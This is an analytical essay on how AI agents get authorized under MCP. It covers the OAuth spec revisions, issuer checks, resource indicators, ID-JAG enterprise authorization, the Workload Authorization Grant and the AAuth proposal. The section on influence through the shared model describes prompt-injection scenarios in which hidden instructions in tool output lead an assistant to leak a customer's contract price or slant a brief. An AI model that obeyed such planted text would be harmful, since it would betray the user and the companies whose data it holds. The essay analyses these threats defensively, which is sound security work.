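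The client could instead check which authorization server sent the reply, an established defense against mix-up attacks. But two tools can share an authorization server. Luo and colleagues give the example of Dropbox's official app and another developer's app with extra features, which both use Dropbox's authorization server. In IETF minutes (2026), Luo makes a similar objection to the draft of OAuth 2.1, a planned revision of the core standard, arguing that checking the server's identity isn't sufficient on its own. The draft accepts such checks only under certain conditions.

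For brokers whose clients all share one registration, the draft offers two remedies. The broker can have each client register separately with every authorization server, which is a lot of work if there are many servers. Or it can show its own consent screen naming the client, but the user may then have to approve two screens in a row. The second remedy takes less work but weakens security, because frequent requests make people less careful.

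Almost all of these duties fall on the client. Lodderstedt and colleagues preferred to leave such checks to servers because there are fewer of them. On an integration platform, though, one client may connect to thousands of apps, and Luo and colleagues argue that fixing that client is more practical than expecting every app's developer to adopt the latest standard. Their argument is convincing for large platforms but less reassuring for a small developer's MCP client, which may connect to just as many unfamiliar servers and have nobody to maintain its security checks.

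### Influence through the shared model

If the assistant's developer follows all this advice, every code reaches the right server and neither tool server receives the other's token. But the model still reads text from both tool servers while deciding what to do next.

Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, describes the danger as cascading trust. Once an agent accepts one server's output as reliable, instructions hidden in that output can affect its later calls to uncompromised servers. For example, instructions hidden in a market report might lead the assistant to include the customer's contract price in its next query to the market-data server. The assistant would read the price with one valid token and send it to the vendor's rival with another, so each server would receive only a permitted request.

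In the other direction, text from the customer-records server might lead the assistant to treat the rival's figures as out of date and leave them out of the brief. No confidential data would leak, but the account manager would get a worse brief and the rival might lose her business.

*Confused ChatGPT* describes a related problem, cross-app context poisoning, in which ChatGPT apps use interfaces OpenAI provides to put misleading text into the model's context. OpenAI's own 32 connectors reach services such as Gmail, GitHub and Slack, and 29 of them require OAuth. Authorization protects each of those accounts separately, but it doesn't keep what the model reads from the accounts apart from what it reads from other developers' apps.

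There is little evidence on how often such influence succeeds. Dhamsania reports that attacks succeeded 78.3% of the time against an agent with five MCP servers. Dhamsania attributes the figure to Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, but cites it through another company's blog. Without details of the attacks or a comparable figure for an agent with one server, the figure doesn't show how much risk each additional server adds.

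Dhamsania also cites a comparison in which only two of ten major MCP risks come from text the agent reads, while the other eight concern areas such as credentials and identity. This is a good reason not to neglect ordinary authorization, though the count doesn't show which risks cause the most harm.

Fett and colleagues' proof doesn't apply here, because it covers only clients that follow a fixed procedure. The developer could have the assistant process each server's text separately, but then the assistant couldn't compare the customer's contract with the market, which is the main reason the account manager connected both servers.

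## The case for keeping OAuth and tightening its rules

Most of the account takeovers that Luo and colleagues found had ordinary OAuth remedies, such as a separate redirect address for each tool. Many OAuth specialists think the problems with agents in general are also familiar and the fixes exist, so developers mainly need to apply them. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, makes this argument about the revision of MCP's rules released on 28 July 2026. Writing for the Agentic AI Foundation, a home for agent standards within the Linux Foundation, he counts six changes to authorization and finds no fundamentally new concept in any of them. OAuth deployments have long had to find the right authorization server, check where a reply came from, keep each server's credentials apart and renew access for jobs that outlast a session. He concludes that organisations need to apply established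 practice consistently across all the parties an agent deals with, rather than adopt a new model of identity.

The dates support him, since three OAuth efforts predate MCP, which first appeared in November 2024 with no authorization rules. *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0*, which lets a client name the server it wants a token for, came out in February 2020. RFC 9207, which lets a client check which authorization server sent a reply, followed in March 2022. Work on Protected Resource Metadata began in 2016.

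A replacement would also lack OAuth's installed base. Many companies already run OAuth servers and employ people who know how to secure them, and researchers have spent years attacking the protocol and proving parts of it sound. Even McGuinness, who thinks agents break OAuth's original assumptions, considers it and the systems around it "too important to bypass". But he attributes OAuth's maturity to the fact that relationships between its clients and servers were set up before they ran, which kept the possible attacks few enough to study. OAuth's safety record is weaker evidence for how secure it will be when clients and servers have no prior relationship.

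### Separating the tool server from the token issuer

The first authorization rules from Model Context Protocol (2025), dated 26 March, had the client look for the authorization server at the tool server's own domain. The rules allowed the two to be separate services, but some developers complained about the burden because they thought anyone who built a tool server would also have to sign users in and issue tokens.

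Parecki (2025), in *Let's fix OAuth in MCP*, replied on 3 April that OAuth had kept the roles of authorization server and tool server separate for over a decade. The authorization server, which he calls a "token factory", makes the tokens, and the tool server only has to check them. The discovery rule was the main thing forcing the two roles to be combined. If the tool server published Protected Resource Metadata instead, it could name an authorization server anywhere, and a client would still need only the tool server's address to start.

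This lets a small developer use a specialist product for sign-in, which is easy to get wrong, and lets a large company reuse its existing sign-in system. PayPal's MCP authorization server has no sign-in page, so it immediately redirects the user to PayPal's existing one, and the client does not detect the extra step. Parecki advises against giving a client one token that works at both the tool server and the company's ordinary API, in line with the 2025 guidance on restricting each token to a particular server.

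Parecki has a stake in the outcome because he co-wrote Protected Resource Metadata and works for Okta, which sells authorization servers. Still, he persuaded MCP's maintainers, who adopted the separation in June.

### What each revision repaired

| Revision | Weakness in the earlier rules | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March 2025 | MCP had no authorization rules | OAuth 2.1, with PKCE for every client |
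| 18 June 2025 | Clients looked for the authorization server at the tool server's domain, and requests didn't name the server a token was for | Protected Resource Metadata and mandatory resource indicators |
| 25 November 2025 | Authorization servers couldn't verify what a newly registered client claimed about itself | Client ID Metadata Documents, plus a procedure for requesting further scopes during a task |
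| 28 July 2026 | Clients had no duty to check which authorization server had replied | Issuer check, and a ban on reusing one authorization server's client credentials at another |

The June revision shifted the focus from malicious clients to malicious tool servers. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) states that resource indicators were made mandatory to prevent "malicious servers from obtaining access tokens".

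The November revision dealt with registration. An MCP client can't register by hand with every authorization server it might meet. Parecki compares this to Mozilla, which couldn't register its Thunderbird mail program with every mail provider. The March rules had therefore recommended Dynamic Client Registration, in which a client sends a description of itself and automatically receives an identifier. But anyone can send a description without a developer account, so a malicious program can claim a well-known name. Signed statements from a trusted third party could have solved this, but McGuinness recounts that nobody ever settled which third parties to trust.

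Parecki had suggested a different method, which the social network Bluesky already used. The client's identifier is a web address, and the authorization server fetches the client's description from it. Model Context Protocol (2025) made this the preferred method for parties with no prior relationship, and the July 2026 revision deprecated Dynamic Client Registration. The underlying specification, *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026), is still an IETF draft.

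Apart from that draft, the main repairs applied OAuth standards that already existed or were about to be published. This is good evidence for Tabata's claim that the fixes exist, but it gives less reason to expect consistent use. MCP's first authorization rules left out resource indicators and the issuer check, which were then five and three years old. The maintainers' release post, Model Context Protocol (2026), also describes authorization as the area where implementers spend most of their integration time. Each repair adds to that work, and how far existing servers have kept up is a separate question.

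### The renewal brief under the July 2026 rules

Suppose the account manager's assistant is a desktop program that has never connected to the customer-records server. It first requests the customer's account without a token. The server refuses with a 401 reply, the standard web response to a caller that hasn't shown it may have access. The refusal protects the vendor and the companies whose records it holds. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the reply should also list the scopes, or permissions, that the request requires. The list protects the account manager from a client that would otherwise ask for every available permission, provided the tool server's operator doesn't list more than the request needs.

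The 401 reply also directs the client to the server's Protected Resource Metadata, which identifies the authorization server to use. This saves the client from guessing but doesn't protect it from a dishonest tool server. McGuinness also points out a practical flaw in the rule that metadata found through a 401 reply must match the requested address exactly. A vendor with separate addresses for accounts, contacts and invoices needs a document for each. A proposed change would let one document cover every address under a shared path.

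Next, the assistant fetches the authorization server's metadata, which includes its issuer, the URL that identifies the server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires the assistant to discard the metadata if this issuer differs from the one it used to look the metadata up. This protects legitimate authorization servers and their users by preventing an impostor from publishing metadata under a legitimate server's name.

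The assistant then identifies itself with a Client ID Metadata Document, which lists its name and permitted redirect addresses. The assistant's identifier is the document's web address, at its developer's domain, where the authorization server retrieves the document. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) has the server check that the document contains that same identifier and lists the redirect address in the request. This protects the account manager from a web service that poses as her assistant, since an impostor can't change a document at the real developer's domain. The impostor could still register a similar-looking domain, and the authorization server's operator must decide which domains to trust.

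The protection is weaker for a desktop program like this one. Its redirect address is on the account manager's computer, where a malicious program could claim the same kind of address, and the consent screen would then show the real assistant's name. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* says that these documents can't prevent such impersonation by themselves. It requires the authorization server to display the host name of the redirect address and recommends an additional warning, which again leaves the decision to the user.

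Before it opens the browser, the assistant records which issuer should send the response. It also puts the address of the customer-records server in the resource parameter of its request, and sends the parameter again when it redeems the code. An authorization server that supports the parameter issues a token that is valid only for that tool server. This protects the account manager and every other tool server that relies on the same authorization server, because a dishonest operator of the customer-records server couldn't use her token at any of the others.

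Once she consents, her browser returns to the assistant with a code and, if the authorization server follows the recommendation, the name of the issuer. The assistant must compare that name, character by character, with the one it recorded before it sends the code anywhere. A mismatch suggests a mix-up attack, so the check protects the honest authorization server and its users. What happens when the reply contains no name depends on the authorization server's metadata:

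| Does the metadata promise an issuer name? | Does the reply contain one? | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Compares it with the recorded issuer |
| Yes | No | Rejects the reply |
| No | Yes | Compares it with the recorded issuer |
| No | No | Proceeds |

The last row is there for authorization servers that haven't adopted RFC 9207. The maintainers expect a later revision to make the name mandatory.

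The assistant can now exchange the code for a token and repeat its original request with that token. The customer-records server must check that it is the token's intended audience. This protects the vendor from its rival, because the customer-records server should reject a token that the market-data supplier has received for its own server, even if both servers use the same authorization server.

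If the customer-records server keeps attachments with an outside storage company, it must not pass the account manager's token to that company. It has to obtain a separate token as a client itself. Dissanayaka explains that a server that forwards tokens becomes another place from which someone could reuse them. The ban protects the storage company, which might otherwise accept a token, wrongly assuming that the vendor had checked it. It also keeps the account manager's token from travelling beyond the server she approved.

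Finally, the assistant tries to save the finished brief to the customer's record, which its read-only scope doesn't cover. The server refuses, this time with a 403 error, and names the missing scope. The assistant then starts a step-up request, which sends the account manager back to the authorization server to approve the new permission. This way, she doesn't have to grant write access before anyone knows whether the task needs it.

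The new request must include the scopes the assistant asked for earlier, so that the assistant keeps them. Tabata presents this as support for long-running work, but it also means that permissions accumulate. Nothing in the step-up procedure removes write access after the assistant has saved the brief. Dissanayaka also criticizes step-up as "human-clicked OAuth stretched over an autonomous caller". The authorization server can confirm that a grant is valid, but another part of the system has to judge whether the agent should have requested it.

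### Whether an issuer check ends mix-ups

Luo told the OAuth group in March 2026 that an issuer check alone isn't sufficient. According to the IETF minutes, Parecki replied that the group needed to provide more guidance, which was a concession. The same objection applies to the July revision of MCP. If the account manager's employer ran one authorization server for both tool servers, replies meant for either would carry the same issuer, so the check couldn't distinguish them.

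The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives attackers less of an opening because its clients take an authorization server's addresses from metadata they have checked, whereas some integration platforms let each app's developer supply them. But the check on the server's name in the reply still relies on the honest authorization server, the one whose code the attacker wants in a mix-up attack. According to MCP's security page, the check gives no protection if that server leaves its name out.

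Luo is right that the check isn't enough. But his remedy is to give each tool a separate redirect address, which MCP could add as another OAuth rule, so his objection doesn't count against keeping OAuth.

### No confirmation of where a token works

The resource parameter has a more basic weakness. A client can use it to ask for a token that works at only one server, but the authorization server has no standard way to tell the client whether it complied. According to *OAuth 2.0 Resource Parameter in Access Token Response* (McGuinness, Hanson and Skokan, 2026), the authorization server may ignore the parameter and issue an unrestricted token, cover only some of the servers the client named, or substitute others according to its own policy, and the client can't tell which it did.

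Sometimes the result is only a refusal that the agent can't explain, but a dishonest tool server can make the problem more serious. Suppose the market-data supplier's metadata names the authorization server that the customer-records vendor uses. The account manager trusts that authorization server and approves a request that looks reasonable. If the authorization server ignores the resource parameter, the assistant may hand the supplier a token that also works at the vendor. The vendor should reject the token when it checks the audience, but only if the audience is narrow enough to distinguish the two servers.

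The assistant can't resolve the doubt by reading the token, because OAuth doesn't require clients to understand tokens and authorization servers name audiences in different ways. One might use the tool server's exact address, while another uses a label for a whole group of services.

McGuinness and colleagues propose that the authorization server return the resource alongside the token. The assistant could then compare that resource with the server it had named and withhold the token if they differed. Authorization servers that ignore the parameter today would have to change before this could help. Until they do, a cautious client would have to treat a missing confirmation as a warning, and might refuse many legitimate servers. The draft was in its fifth version on 25 October 2026, but the OAuth group hadn't adopted it.

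McGuinness and colleagues also acknowledge that confirmation can't stop a dishonest tool server from reusing a token after the client has sent it. To prevent this, they recommend proof of possession, because the tool server wouldn't have the client's secret key. McGuinness argues elsewhere that proof of possession should be the default for agents, and notes that FAPI 2.0, a security profile for financial services, already requires it. Under MCP's July rules, clients still send bearer tokens.

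This objection is stronger against the claim that the fixes exist, because one of the two is an early draft and the other is an established standard that MCP's core rules don't require.

### Permissions for individual tools

Dhamsania argues more broadly that MCP standardised how agents find and call tools but not how callers prove who they are or what they may access. The claim about identity is out of date, since MCP now specifies how a client identifies itself and obtains a token. The claim about permissions is largely correct, because each tool server's operator defines its own scopes. One vendor might separate reading an account from exporting the whole database, while another covers both with a single permission.

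According to the Model Context Protocol rules of November 2025, a general-purpose client usually knows too little about a service to choose among its scopes. So when the 401 reply doesn't specify which scopes to request, the client requests every scope listed in the tool server's metadata. The maintainers intend that list to contain only the scopes needed for basic use, but the operator decides how long it is.

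Defenders of the current design can reply that MCP already allows much finer control. A tool server may decide which scopes a request needs based on the request's details, so the customer-records vendor could require a separate permission for each account. A universal list of permissions would also be hard to write, because MCP servers offer tools for everything from sales databases to design software.

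The July revision made it easier for someone other than the vendor to set rules. The tool's name is now sent in a header, outside the body of the message, and a tool server can have selected arguments sent there too. The account manager's employer could route all the assistant's calls through a gateway, a checkpoint in front of both tool servers. The gateway could allow the tool that opens an account and block the one that exports the database, without reading each message in full.

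Someone still has to write those rules for each server and revise them when its tools change. The gateway might detect which account the assistant was opening, but the headers wouldn't show whether the renewal brief required that access.

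## The case for letting an identity provider decide

A gateway lets the account manager's employer filter what her assistant does at a tool server after it has connected. Some engineers want the employer to decide earlier, before the assistant gets a token for that server. Under their proposal, the company's identity provider would make the decision instead of the account manager or the assistant. An identity provider is the service that signs employees in to their work applications and confirms their identity to each one.

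Companies already use identity providers to control which applications each employee can open. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026) point out in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* that this control doesn't extend to connections between applications. When one application uses OAuth to reach an employee's data in another, the two connect directly, and the identity provider has no record of the connection. The company therefore knows who can open the customer database but not which programs those people have connected to it.

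### The argument against asking each employee

Paul Carleton, an MCP maintainer who works at Anthropic, argues in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (2026) that consent screens don't suit companies, though they may suit consumers, who decide what can access their own data. The customer records belong to the account manager's employer, and she may not know what its security policy allows. The ordinary flow also doesn't require her to use her work identity, so she could connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake.

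Employees also see too many requests. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Implementing enterprise-managed MCP authorization in Keycloak*, Tabata and a colleague at Hitachi warn of consent fatigue, in which people who must authorize every tool start approving requests blindly. They give no figures, but the idea is plausible, and OAuth's designers were already worried in 2013 about users approving things they don't understand.

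If 500 employees each authorize a dozen tools, the security team has no single list of the 6,000 grants and can't apply one policy to them. When someone leaves, an administrator has to revoke access at each service separately.

The ordinary flow can also push people towards worse workarounds. Supabase, which hosts databases, had no good way for a whole team to use its service through Claude. Its security chief says in Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* that either a user had to be an owner of the organisation's account or the organisation had to give everyone personal access tokens. Supabase now defers to the identity provider and limits Claude to each person's existing permissions, according to *Enterprise-managed auth for the Supabase MCP server* (cemal_kilic and gregnr, 2026).

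### How the exchange works

MCP's maintainers declared their version of this idea, the Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension, stable on 18 June 2026. It relies on the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, or ID-JAG, a short-lived statement that an identity provider signs for one authorization server. JWT, short for JSON Web Token, is a common format for signed statements. Identity companies call the general pattern Cross App Access.

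Suppose the account manager's assistant now runs on its developer's servers. This matters because Parecki and colleagues recommend ID-JAG only for confidential clients, and a desktop program that can't keep a secret should still send her to a consent screen. An administrator at her company has approved the customer-records server for sales staff, and the vendor has set up its authorization server to trust the company's identity provider. The exchange then has four steps:

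1. The account manager signs in to the assistant through the identity provider, which gives the assistant an identity assertion. This is a signed statement of who she is, and it names the assistant as its audience.
2. The assistant sends the assertion back to the identity provider and requests an ID-JAG for the vendor's authorization server. The provider checks that the assertion is valid and that it issued it to this same client. It then applies the company's policy, which may depend on her role, her groups or how she signed in. It can refuse, grant fewer scopes or require a stronger sign-in. If it agrees, it signs an ID-JAG that names her, the assistant, the vendor's authorization server and any permissions it has granted.
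3. The assistant presents the ID-JAG to the vendor's authorization server and proves its own identity. The server checks the signature and expiry time, confirms that the ID-JAG names it as the sole audience, and confirms that the client presenting it is the one it names. It then applies the vendor's own policy, which may allow less than the company did, and issues an access token.
4. The assistant calls the customer-records server with that token. The server checks it like any other access token and never deals with the identity provider.

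The account manager sees a sign-in page at the first step and no consent screen at any point.

The identity provider can stop the assistant from getting a token, but it can't force the vendor to issue one. Atlassian, which has implemented the exchange for its products, emphasizes that its authorization server stays in control of its access tokens. The extension therefore gives an outside identity provider less control over access to a company's data than its name suggests.

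The exchange also prevents some of the attacks that Luo and colleagues found, although its promoters emphasize convenience. Session fixation requires a victim to follow a link and complete an authorization that someone else started. With the exchange, connecting a tool requires no browser redirect once the user has signed in, so an attacker has no such link to send. A dishonest tool server could still name an authorization server it secretly controls, but the identity provider would refuse to issue an ID-JAG for a server that no administrator had approved.

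### How fast access ends

The vendor's authorization server should not issue a refresh token in this exchange. When the access token expires, the assistant has to present an ID-JAG again. If the old ID-JAG has also expired, the identity provider applies the company's current policy before signing a new one, so an employee who has left the company won't get one.

The exchange doesn't guarantee that revocation at the identity provider takes effect immediately across all clients, although Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, the extension's documentation, makes this stronger claim. An access token that the vendor has already issued keeps working until it expires or the vendor revokes it, as Anthropic tells administrators on its help page. In Parecki and colleagues' sample exchange, the ID-JAG lasts five minutes but the access token lasts 24 hours.

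Companies and vendors can narrow this gap with shorter-lived access tokens, which the assistant can renew without employees having to click anything. Another option is the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, an OpenID specification that lets an identity provider notify other services immediately when it revokes a session. DeCock (2026) recommends it in *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* to developers who need immediate revocation, but the identity provider and the receiving service must both support it.

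### Adoption so far

Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension, and it has a commercial interest in the outcome because it sells identity services. It describes Cross App Access as a protocol it leads, and counted more than 25 early adopters on 23 June (Okta, 2026). Among clients, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's code editor Visual Studio Code support the extension. Seven tool providers took part in the June launch: Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase. Datadog, Notion and Slack have since joined them in Claude, where the feature has moved from beta to general availability on the Team and Enterprise plans.

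An IT engineer at one of Anthropic's customers says in Anthropic's announcement that the company connected 2,000 employees through Okta with no extra steps for them. That is good evidence that the extension saves work, but none of the announcement's endorsements provides evidence about whether fewer agents misuse their access.

The extension works only if the identity provider, the client and the tool server's authorization server all support it. The Model Context Protocol has set up an interest group to find incompatibilities between them. Support is rarest among identity providers. Okta is still the only one that works with Claude, so a company that uses another provider has to wait or switch.

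Keycloak, an open-source identity system that companies can run themselves, could reduce this dependence. Tabata and his colleague are adding ID-JAG to it in two parts. The first lets a tool vendor's authorization server accept ID-JAGs, and is included in Keycloak 26.7 as an experimental feature not recommended for production. The second lets an identity provider issue them, and Keycloak's developers were still reviewing it on 9 September 2026. An employer needs the second part to make these decisions with its own software.

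The standard isn't finished either. ID-JAG is a draft of the IETF's OAuth group, and the version of 21 May 2026 was set to expire on 22 November. It builds on OAuth Identity Chaining, a more general specification for passing authority between organisations. According to DeCock, the IETF's steering group approved that specification over the summer, and it is on track to become a Proposed Standard.

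### Agents that act as themselves

ID-JAG lets an agent act for an employee who has signed in, but some workplace agents don't act for anyone in particular. In Claude Tag, an Anthropic product, for example, each agent belongs to a Slack channel. Curity's *AI Agent Access Control* notes that such agents have several users and may keep working long after the person who started a task has logged off. This raises the question of whose permissions they should have.

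ID-JAG does not handle the agent's identity well. A client can include in its request a credential that identifies the agent, but Parecki and colleagues don't specify how the identity provider should check it or whether the ID-JAG should mention the agent. They also warn that the client's identity can't substitute for the agent's.

*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) explains that the person who creates an agent usually isn't authorized to set up credentials for it at each service. As a result, all of a company's agents often end up sharing one credential, and the service can't tell which agent did what. This account fits the survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, in which nearly half of organisations ran agents on shared keys.

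The Workload Authorization Grant (WAG) gives each agent its own identity. The platform that hosts the agent signs a short-lived statement identifying it, and the agent exchanges that statement for an access token at the tool vendor's authorization server. An administrator configures the authorization server once to trust the platform's signing service. After that, the server can't reject an agent merely because it is new. The server's own policy determines what the agent may do, and can use properties the platform asserts, such as the agent's group or role.

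In the first version, dated 3 August 2026, Carleton required a platform to use a separate issuer for each customer, so that trusting one company's agents wouldn't mean trusting another's. An agent also keeps its identifier when renamed, and no later agent can be given the same one. In Claude Tag, deleting a Slack channel and creating it again produces a new agent with a new identifier. But Anthropic doesn't show these identifiers in its administration console, so an investigator has to find them in the tokens or in server logs.

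Suppose an agent in the sales team's channel prepared the renewal brief under WAG. The customer-records vendor's log could show which agent had opened the three extra accounts, which is an improvement on a shared key. But the agent would be using its own permissions, so a colleague in the channel who isn't allowed to open those accounts might be able to learn what is in them by asking the agent. WAG doesn't cover acting on behalf of a user. It is intended to work alongside other methods of delegation, but leaves the details to future documents.

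The current version, by Carleton, Steele and colleagues (2026), is dated 2 November and expires on 6 May 2027. Its five authors work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Okta, Defakto Security and Ping Identity, but the draft doesn't represent their employers' positions. They call it "early, exploratory" and say it doesn't describe a shipped design. The draft has no formal standing at the IETF.

Five weeks later, Anthropic's *Workload Authorization Grant* (2026) described WAG as "an open standard". That description is premature, although companies are using WAG. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic tests giving Claude agents their own credentials*, reports that Anthropic is testing it openly in Claude Tag and, for teams that request access, in Claude Managed Agents, a product for building agents. Datadog and PostHog accept the grants at their MCP servers, and CVS Health, a pharmacy and insurance company, uses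 them to connect agents to its internal tools. These companies may have to rewrite their software if the draft changes.

WAG also shifts some power to the AI platform, which vouches for its own agents and asserts the properties that determine their access. The customer's identity provider doesn't have to be involved. Curity, which sells identity software, makes a similar criticism of Anthropic's design for Claude Tag, saying it risks moving too much authorization logic from the company's own systems into an AI workspace. A company can avoid this by having its tool servers trust an identity provider that vouches for agents from several platforms. Defakto's product supports this, and Okta is working on an integration.

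### What a central decision costs

Under Enterprise-Managed Authorization, the account manager's employer can give the assistant access to data without her consent. That seems right for customer records, which aren't hers, but it is harder to justify for her Slack messages or the notes Granola takes in her meetings. The Model Context Protocol's documentation calls user consent "ideal" for consumers because it gives people control over what accesses their data. Employees have some interest in that control too, and without a consent screen they may not know what the assistant can read.

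The extension may also give agents more access. Carleton complains that the burden of authorizing tools one by one keeps most of them switched off, and he wants everything connected when employees first log in. But an assistant that starts with ten servers instead of the two the renewal brief requires can leak more data and may read text from more outsiders. It also keeps that access for as long as the account manager holds the role, well after the brief is finished.

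The central record is also incomplete. The identity provider logs its decisions to issue ID-JAGs, but it takes no part in the calls that follow, so its log doesn't show which customers' accounts the assistant opened. If the company has approved both the customer-records server and the market-data server, hidden instructions in a market report can still make the assistant misuse the customer records. Rebholz, in *Anthropic Enterprise-Managed Auth*, warns that the feature "fixes the problem just enough to make you think you've solved it", but he still thinks every company should turn it on.

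Relying on one identity provider also concentrates risk. If the provider goes down, assistants can't get new ID-JAGs for any of the company's managed tools. An attacker who takes over an administrator's account could approve access to all of them. Single sign-on already creates both risks for human employees, and the extension creates them for agents too, which can do more damage in an hour than an employee can.

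If a company leaves individual sign-in enabled, Claude falls back on it when the identity provider route fails. But that brings back the consent screens and untracked accounts that the company wanted to get rid of. Administrators can instead require a tool to connect only through the identity provider, but then an outage locks everyone out of that tool. Employees can still add personal connectors, so some connections may remain outside the central record.

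The extension is least useful to people who use agents on their own. Parecki and colleagues say the same pattern could work with consumer identity providers, but the operator of each authorization server would first have to configure it to trust that provider. The server must also know the client in advance, and Anthropic doesn't support automatic client registration with this extension. The extension thus avoids the dangers of connecting a client to an unfamiliar server by requiring someone to establish the relationship beforehand. It is optional in the Model Context Protocol, and a freelancer who connects her assistant to a tool server she has just found still has to decide for herself whether to approve the access requested on a consent screen.

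## The case for a new protocol built around agents

Enterprise-Managed Authorization can't help the freelancer because nobody has introduced her assistant to the tool server in advance. Dick Hardt, who edited the 2012 OAuth standard, now argues that agents need a protocol that doesn't depend on such introductions. On 1 June 2026 he told the IETF's OAuth group that "OAuth doesn't have the right foundation for what we need", according to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026). He added that people should keep using OAuth if it meets their needs.

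In *AAuth Protocol*, Hardt (2026) presents his alternative, AAuth, as a way for an agent to identify itself to services it has never contacted, get permission partway through a task and explain what it is doing. Flanagan (2026) notes in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* that Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White independently gave the same name to a proposal that would extend OAuth instead.

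### What Hardt thinks OAuth gets wrong

Hardt's main complaint is that an OAuth client has no identity of its own. Each authorization server issues its own identifier for the client, so the one a program has at Google doesn't work at GitHub. This was tolerable when a developer could register a program by hand at the few services it used, but an agent finds services while it runs. He thinks API keys are no better, because developers must copy these secrets to wherever a program runs, and they will eventually leak.

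Some companies already use workload identity systems, such as SPIFFE, which let a running program prove its identity without a shared secret. Hardt objects that these systems work only within one company, while an agent's task may involve several.

Hardt began work on AAuth after implementing authorization for his own company's MCP server. In *Software Is Changing*, he complains that today's protocols treat a pending decision as an error, although people take time to answer. He also points out that permission to read mail looks the same whether an agent is summarizing messages or scraping them.

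Manu Sporny, whose company Digital Bazaar started work on signing web requests, wrote in August 2025 that developers had repeatedly leaked credentials through OAuth because they didn't understand how it worked. He has a stake in the alternative, but developers' mistakes also caused many of the account takeovers that Luo and colleagues found.

Hardt's main example is MCP, which adopted OAuth and soon needed Dynamic Client Registration, a method that gives an agent a different identifier at each server. This criticism is partly out of date, because MCP's preferred method is now Client ID Metadata Documents, which let a client use the same identifier at every server. But all running copies of an application share that identifier. AAuth gives each copy its own identifier and key, so a service can block one faulty copy without blocking the rest.

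Hardt also criticizes OAuth's use of bearer tokens. He recommends DPoP, OAuth's proof-of-possession extension, for existing deployments. But he argues that DPoP protects a token the client already has, whereas an AAuth agent can identify itself before the service has given it anything.

The Grant Negotiation and Authorization Protocol (GNAP), which the IETF has already standardized, also works without advance registration and uses proof of possession by default. Hardt considered extending it but decided not to. In GNAP, as in OAuth, the server that holds the data only checks tokens, while he wants it to sign a statement of the access it requires. He also thinks GNAP leaves so many choices open that developers must make dozens of decisions before their systems can work together.

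### An identity without registration

An AAuth agent gets its identity from an agent provider, which could be the company that hosts the agent. The agent creates a private key and a matching public key, then authenticates to the provider by whatever method its platform supports. The provider issues an agent token, a signed statement that ties the public key to the agent's identifier. The identifier resembles an email address, with the agent's name before the @ sign and the provider's domain after it.

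A tool server can check this token even if it has never dealt with the agent before, and it doesn't need to ask anyone for information about that particular agent. It fetches the provider's public keys from a standard address at the provider's domain and uses them to verify the token's signature. It then verifies that the agent signed the request with the private key that matches the token. Neither the agent nor its developer needs to have an account at the server already.

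This check establishes which provider vouches for the agent. But anyone with a domain can set up a provider, so the tool server still has to decide how much access to give an agent from a domain it doesn't recognize.

The agent signs every request using HTTP Message Signatures, an IETF standard. The signature must cover the request's method, host and path, and the header that carries the token, so someone who captured a signed request to read a record couldn't change it to delete the record or redirect it to a different server. The agent also signs the time, and servers by default reject signatures more than 60 seconds old.

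The minimum signature doesn't cover the body of the request, although a server may require one that does. MCP clients put a tool call's arguments in the body, so a tool server that accepted the minimum signature could identify the calling agent but would have to rely on HTTPS to ensure that nobody had altered the arguments.

AAuth uses three main tokens, all of which expire quickly:

| Token | Issuer | What it does | Maximum lifetime |
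|---|---|---|---|
| Agent token | Agent provider | Ties the agent's identifier to its key | 24 hours (recommended) |
| Resource token | Tool server | Describes the access the agent needs | 5 minutes (recommended) |
| Auth token | The user's or the tool server's side | Grants access to one tool server | 1 hour (required) |

### How a tool server identifies itself

The resource token is Hardt's biggest departure from how OAuth divides work. The tool server signs it with a key published at the server's domain, and includes the agent's identifier, a fingerprint of the agent's key and the scope the server requires. Before using the resource token, the agent must verify that it came from the server the agent called. The agent must then check that the auth token names that same server as its audience. McGuinness and colleagues are trying to add a similar check to OAuth.

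The server's signature proves only that the server controls its domain. HTTPS also proves this, but only to the agent at the other end of the connection. A resource token lets other parties check it too, so whoever asks the account manager for consent can reliably tell her which server is requesting it. She still has to judge whether the server's operator is honest.

Hardt writes that resource tokens prevent confused-deputy attacks, by which he means that an attacker can't substitute one server for another during authorization. Even with these tokens, an agent can still misuse genuine access because of text it has read.

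### Four ways to get access

AAuth also introduces the person server, or PS, which represents whoever the agent acts for. This "person" may be an individual or an organization, and Hardt specifies that nobody else may choose the PS. It asks for consent, confirms the user's identity to tool servers, and supplies agents with auth tokens. Revision 10 defines four modes of access, two of which need no PS:

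| Mode | Parties besides the agent | How the agent gets access |
|---|---|---|
| Identity-based | Tool server | The server recognizes the agent and applies its own rules |
| Resource-managed | Tool server | The server handles authorization itself, usually by sending the user to its own consent or sign-in page |
| PS-asserted | Tool server, PS | The PS confirms who the user is and what she agreed to, and the server applies its own rules |
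| Federated | Tool server, PS, access server | The PS asks the tool server's access server, which applies the server's policy and issues the auth token |

Identity-based access can replace API keys. Resource-managed access lets a company keep its OAuth system, because the tool server can wrap an ordinary OAuth token inside another token that works only in requests the agent has signed. It also lets a new user open an account, pay and give consent in response to her agent's first call, so the call itself serves as the registration.

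Federated access resembles the ID-JAG exchange, but in ID-JAG the vendor must first configure its authorization server to trust the identity provider. An AAuth access server can establish trust during the first request. It may request payment from the PS, have the user sign in and confirm which PS she uses, or request details such as her email address.

Two of these modes preserve a weakness of OAuth, which is that the user has to judge whether a page is genuine. In resource-managed access, the tool server chooses the page where the user signs in. In federated access, it chooses the access server, which may also send her to a page of its own. A dishonest tool server could exploit either choice to send her to a fake page.

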